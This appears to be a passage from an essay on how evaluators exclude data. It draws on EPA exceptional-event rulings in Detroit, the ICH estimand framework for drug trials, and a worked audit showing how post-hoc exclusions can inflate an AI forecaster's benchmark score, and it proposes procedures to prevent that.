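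Removing a day requires an "exceptional event". *Sierra Club v. EPA* (White, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the legal test. The event must affect air quality, be beyond reasonable control, and be either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur in the same place. A natural event can therefore recur every summer and still qualify. The state must show a clear causal link between the event and the high reading, and the EPA decides after a public comment period.

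EPA's *Exceptional Events* (2025) defends the rule on the grounds that states often cannot prevent wildfires, so counting the smoke against them "can be unfair". Tighter limits on Detroit's factories would not reduce the smoke from a forest fire in Canada. EPA's *Treatment of Air Quality Monitoring Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* adds that the rule spares states unreasonable planning requirements, and that every use of the data is open to public review.

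This is a good defence if a regulator needs the figure to show how well a state controls local pollution, but residents may need one that includes fire smoke, because they breathe it whoever is to blame. *Wildland Fires Worsened Population Exposure to PM2.5 Pollution* calculates both versions for fine particles. At an annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, 41% of monitoring sites would be in areas that fail if smoke is excluded, and 50% if it is included. Including smoke also raises the number of people in those areas from about 167 million to 198 million.

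The rule also works in only one direction. Mathias and Wayland (2023), two EPA officials, explain that a state can exclude data only if an event pushed a reading over the limit or led to a violation, and also affected a regulatory decision. A state never has to remove days when unusual weather made the air cleaner than normal.

Exclusions are concentrated in places near the pollution limit, because they are worth requesting only when they could change a verdict. *Revealed*, a journalistic investigation by Peterson, Bergin and colleagues, found that regulators had recorded almost 700 exceptional events since 2016 and that the EPA had adjusted the data for 139 of them, in more than 70 counties. Greater Los Angeles hardly appears, although its air is among the worst in the country, because it is so far over the limits that removing a few days would not help. Regulators flagged 19 wildfire events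 in 2016 and 65 in 2020. As fires become more common, the gap between the official record and the air people breathe will probably widen.

### Two rounds of exclusions in Detroit

In June 2022, while Michigan was waiting for the EPA to declare that Detroit met the ozone limit, the city's readings exceeded it on two consecutive days. Michigan blamed Canadian wildfires. The EPA agreed to exclude both days and declared in May 2023 that the area met the limit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, arguing that Detroit could not have passed without the exclusion.

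One of its objections concerned Michigan's comparison of the two days with earlier days of similar weather, which was meant to show that ozone would normally have been lower. Michigan had left several similar days out of the comparison because smoke might have affected them too, but had not shown that it did. Leaving out those days helped to justify excluding the two days in question. White upheld the EPA's decision in December 2025 because Michigan had also submitted satellite images, smoke measurements and other evidence. The court asked only whether the EPA had considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably, so its ruling does not establish that smoke caused the readings.

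The court nevertheless cancelled Detroit's clean status, because Michigan had not adopted pollution controls that were due. Eleven weeks later, Michigan asked the EPA to exclude six more readings, from June and July 2023. The EPA agreed, and in November 2026 it ruled that Detroit had met its August 2024 deadline. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026) reports that objectors complained about the delay of two and a half years. The EPA replied that Michigan had filed within three months of the court's ruling. That is a fair answer to the complaint about delay, but by 2026 everyone could see which readings had to be excluded for Detroit to pass. The EPA had dropped most of its deadlines for such requests in 2016, according to EPA's *Exceptional Events Rule* (2024).

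The law does require the EPA to check, at one point, whether an unusual event helped an area's record as well as whether one hurt it. Before declaring an area clean, the EPA must find that lasting cuts in emissions caused the improvement. In Detroit's case, the Sierra Club argued that pandemic lockdowns might have caused it. The EPA answered that Detroit's ozone had risen from 2019 to 2020, even though people drove less.

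This system is more careful than most AI benchmarks, because the party that benefits cannot approve its own request and the evidence is public. But the state can still wait for the results before deciding which days to ask to exclude. Outside challenges don't make up for that, since *Court backs EPA's use of compliance waiver for Detroit smog* (E&E News, 2025) describes the Sierra Club's lawsuit as rare.

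### Naming each disruption beforehand

Drug trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking the drug, switch to another or die. Researchers used to put off many decisions about how to count these patients until the analysis, when they could already see which choice made the drug look better. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, asks them to decide before designing the trial. An "estimand" is a precise statement of the effect the trial will measure, including how the trial will handle each kind of disruptive event.

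The guideline describes five strategies, and each has a counterpart in forecasting or AI evaluation.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a tournament or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result even if they took an extra drug | Score the question as it resolved, strike or no strike |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if no extra drug had been available | Estimate whether the terminal would have reached a million without the strike |
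| Composite | Count stopping because of side effects as a failure | Count a run that exceeds its memory limit as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use results up to the time the patient stopped | Score the work a system finished before the machine broke down |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would tolerate the drug | Compare two systems only on tasks that neither would refuse |

Researchers can use different strategies for different events in the same trial, as long as they state them. The hypothetical strategy needs the most care because it estimates a result that nobody observes, so ICH expects researchers to describe the imagined situation exactly. For example, "without the strike" could mean that the workers accepted the employer's offer or that the port found other workers, and the terminal might have handled a different number of containers in each case.

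The last strategy is easy to get wrong. ICH warns against comparing patients who had no disruption on one drug with patients who had none on the other, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patient. In an invented AI example, two equally good systems would each solve 90% of 50 easy tasks and 40% of 50 hard ones, but the first refuses 30 hard tasks and the second 30 easy ones. The first scores 76% on the tasks it accepts, and the second scores 54%. Each scores 65% on the 40 tasks that both accept.

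ICH also asks researchers to count each kind of disruption in each group, record when it happened, and label every analysis as planned beforehand, added while they still didn't know who had received which drug, or added after they knew. Tournament organisers could use the middle category too, for a rule written after a strike but before anyone has looked at the forecasts. Such a rule is weaker than one written in advance but much stronger than one written after seeing the scores.

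No list covers every possible event. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), from a group working on how to apply the guideline, says it is unclear whether researchers must list very rare events. Some people think only the treatment policy strategy can cover an unlisted event, because it uses the result whatever happened. This suggests that forecasting questions with usable answers should also count unless a listed ground removes them.

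### A procedure for whoever writes the rules

1. List the grounds for annulling, excluding or pausing before anyone submits a forecast or starts a run. For each ground, name the evidence that will show it has occurred and state what will happen to the affected items. "The statistics office has published no figure by 31 March" is a usable ground. "Exceptional circumstances" is not.

2. Name the person or panel who will decide, and a substitute. Nobody should decide whose own forecasts, product or prize money depends on the answer. A company testing its own model can at least give the job to someone outside the team that built it.

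3. Hide the forecasts and scores from the decider. For a disputed question, that person needs the wording and the evidence. For a crashed run, they need the machine's records, with the final grade removed. They will often know how an event turned out, but they don't need to know who predicted it.

4. Search for the ground in every item, including those on which the system did well. An audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's of the tasks that o3 failed, is one-sided. A ground such as "major disruption to trade" should also cover a sudden trade deal that made forecasts come true.

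5. Keep the forecasts, outputs and provisional scores for everything that drops out. The EPA's database is a good model here. A state marks a reading with a flag, and the flag changes the official statistics only if the EPA agrees.

6. Publish a log. Each entry should give the item, the ground, the date on which that ground entered the rules, who asked for the exclusion and when, and who decided. Michigan's second request shows why the dates matter. Without them, an outsider could not tell that it came after the court had cancelled Detroit's clean status.

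7. Choose the headline figure in advance, and publish the result with and without the exclusions beside it. METR did this with its three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an annulled question has no answer at all, give the range of scores that it could have produced.

The third step does the most to prevent favouritism, because whoever decides on an exclusion can't see who would benefit from it. The fifth matters most for outsiders, who can correct a bad exclusion later if the forecasts still exist.

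### Auditing a record

Many records come from people who followed none of these steps. In an invented example, a company reports that its AI forecaster beat a rival on a set of 200 questions, with a Brier score of 0.150 to the rival's 0.160. In a footnote, the company says it left 16 questions "distorted by the shipping crisis" out of both scores. It added this ground for exclusion after the crisis had begun.

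An auditor can learn a good deal before seeing any of the missing forecasts. A Brier score on one question lies between 0 and 1. If a forecaster averages S on the questions that count, and m of the N questions are missing, the full score must lie between these limits:

Best case = (N − m) × S / N

Worst case = ((N − m) × S + m) / N

For the company's forecaster, the best case is 184 × 0.150 / 200 = 0.138, and the worst is (27.6 + 16) / 200 = 0.218. The rival's best and worst cases are 0.147 and 0.227. The ranges overlap almost completely, so there are enough exclusions to decide which forecaster scores better.

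The limits are extreme, because reaching them takes absolute certainty on all 16 questions. A more useful figure is how badly the forecaster would have to do on the missing questions, relative to the rival, to lose its lead:

Threshold = (N − m) × lead / m = 184 × 0.010 / 16 = 0.115

If the company's forecaster did worse than the rival by more than 0.115 on average on those 16 questions, the rival was better overall. ICH calls this kind of calculation a tipping point analysis. Someone had a reason to remove the 16 questions, so they are not a random sample, and the gap on them could be much larger than the 0.010 gap on the published questions.

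Sometimes the forecasts are available but the answers are missing. Suppose the company's forecaster said 70% on all 16 questions and the rival said 60%. The company's forecaster does better by 0.07 on each question whose answer is Yes and worse by 0.13 on each whose answer is No. Its lead would then disappear only if at least 15 of the 16 answers were No. The separate ranges of possible scores would still overlap, from 0.145 to 0.177 for the company's forecaster and from 0.160 to 0.176 for the rival. This overlap makes the lead look less safe than it is, because calculating the ranges separately allows the same question to end in Yes for one forecaster and No for the other.

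In this case, the auditor recovers the forecasts and the answers, and scores the 16 questions by their original criteria. The company's forecaster averaged 0.45 on them and the rival 0.20, a gap of 0.25, which is more than twice the threshold.

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Company's forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Best case | 0.138 | 0.147 |
| Worst case | 0.218 | 0.227 |
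| Scored with the recovered forecasts | 0.174 | 0.163 |

The rival wins, 0.163 to 0.174, so the company's claim to have won depends on the exclusion. The footnote did not reveal this. The result does not prove that the rival is the better forecaster, because all 16 questions depended on one crisis.

### Checking whether exclusions cluster on bad results

The auditor must next find out whether the company removed hard questions or just its own failures. Suppose its forecaster leaned towards the wrong answer on 50 of the 200 questions, and 12 of those 50 were among the 16 removed. A random selection of 16 would contain about four of the 50 on average, and would contain 12 or more only about once in 60,000 tries.

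But a single failure to foresee the crisis could have produced all 12 errors, so the rival's scores are a better guide. The rival's average rose only from 0.160 to 0.20, while the company's forecaster went from 0.150 to 0.45. If the questions had been impossibly hard, the rival should have done much worse on them too, so most of the worsening was specific to the company's forecaster.

Exclusions can cluster among wrong forecasts without any cheating. An honest analyst who believes that a crisis made some questions unfair will remove them, and a forecaster who missed the crisis will tend to have got those questions wrong. Removing them still inflates the score. The studies of English doctors had a similar difficulty because excluded patients would naturally miss more targets than others, and the recorded reasons helped to separate plausible exclusions from doubtful ones. Here the auditor can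 check whether the crisis affected each excluded question, and whether other questions it affected stayed in. If the company dropped a question about freight rates that its forecaster got wrong but kept a similar one that it got right, the crisis doesn't explain the exclusion.

### Trying the same rule on other periods

A fair reason for excluding questions should apply in any year. The auditor therefore writes the company's footnote as a rule, such as "leave out questions affected by a major disruption to shipping", and applies it to the previous year's 200 questions. Suppose a canal closure that year affected 14 of them. The company kept those 14 in the score, and its forecaster happened to do very well on them, averaging 0.08 against the rival's 0.16. Over all 200 questions, the company's forecaster scored 0.145 and the rival 0.147.

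The auditor can now combine the two years in three ways.

| Treatment of shipping disruptions | Company's forecaster | Rival | Lead of the company's forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded only in the second year, as published | 0.147 | 0.153 | 0.006 |
| Excluded in both years | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Counted in both years | 0.160 | 0.155 | −0.004 |

Applying the rule consistently halves the lead, and counting everything reverses it. The company might still be able to justify the second row if its customers have no interest in shipping, but it can't justify the first, which removes the disruption that hurt its forecaster and keeps the one that helped.

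The auditor should choose the other periods before looking at their scores, to avoid picking the ones that give a convenient result. Applying the rule mechanically is also better, even if it produces some odd exclusions. The IEEE 1366 formula for storms can be applied this way to any year's data, but with a criterion like "distorted by the crisis", the auditor has to guess what the company would have considered a distortion.

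### What the safeguards cost

Strict rules sometimes give an unfair answer. Suppose the rules allow annulment only if a question's source publishes no figure, but the source publishes one with the decimal point in the wrong place and corrects it a day after the deadline. The wrong figure still counts. Organisers can allow for such cases by letting whoever decides on annulments make a written exception before seeing any scores, and by publishing the results with and without the exception. If exceptions become common, the list of grounds for annulment needs revising before the next round.

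In some fields, banning exclusions would be worse than allowing them. Doctors paid by results would have a reason to avoid patients who are likely to refuse treatment, and an area downwind of a forest fire might have to impose costly pollution controls that could not clear its air. The case for allowing exclusions in AI evaluations is similar but weaker, because evaluators can often repeat a run.

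Demanding proof for every exclusion also takes work, and favours whoever has the resources to do it. Peterson and colleagues report that some regulators spent millions of dollars of public money on research and requests, and that in more than half of the states that won exclusions, business interests had pressed for them. The EPA calls the process burdensome. EPA (2026) announced new tools in June to help states prepare requests faster, and said it was still revising the rule. Easier requests would help poorer agencies, but would probably also increase the number of exclusions. Tournament organisers can avoid much of this by looking for affected questions themselves, instead of waiting for complaints from the entrants with the most time.

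Even when scores are hidden, the person deciding whether to exclude a run may learn how well the system was doing. To judge whether the machine or the AI system caused a crash, they may have to read the whole run, which will often make it obvious whether the system was succeeding. Comparing their verdicts with those of a second reviewer who sees only the machine's records can at least show how often that knowledge changes the decision.

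Publishing the log can expose tests that have to stay secret. If an entry explains that a task's hidden test required a function name the task never mentioned, developers learn what the test checks, and future models may learn it too. Evaluators can publish the ground for each decision, the dates and the effect on every system's score while withholding the task itself. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full log, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters an entry. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but an outside auditor with access to the file can use it to confirm that nobody rewrote the log after seeing the results.
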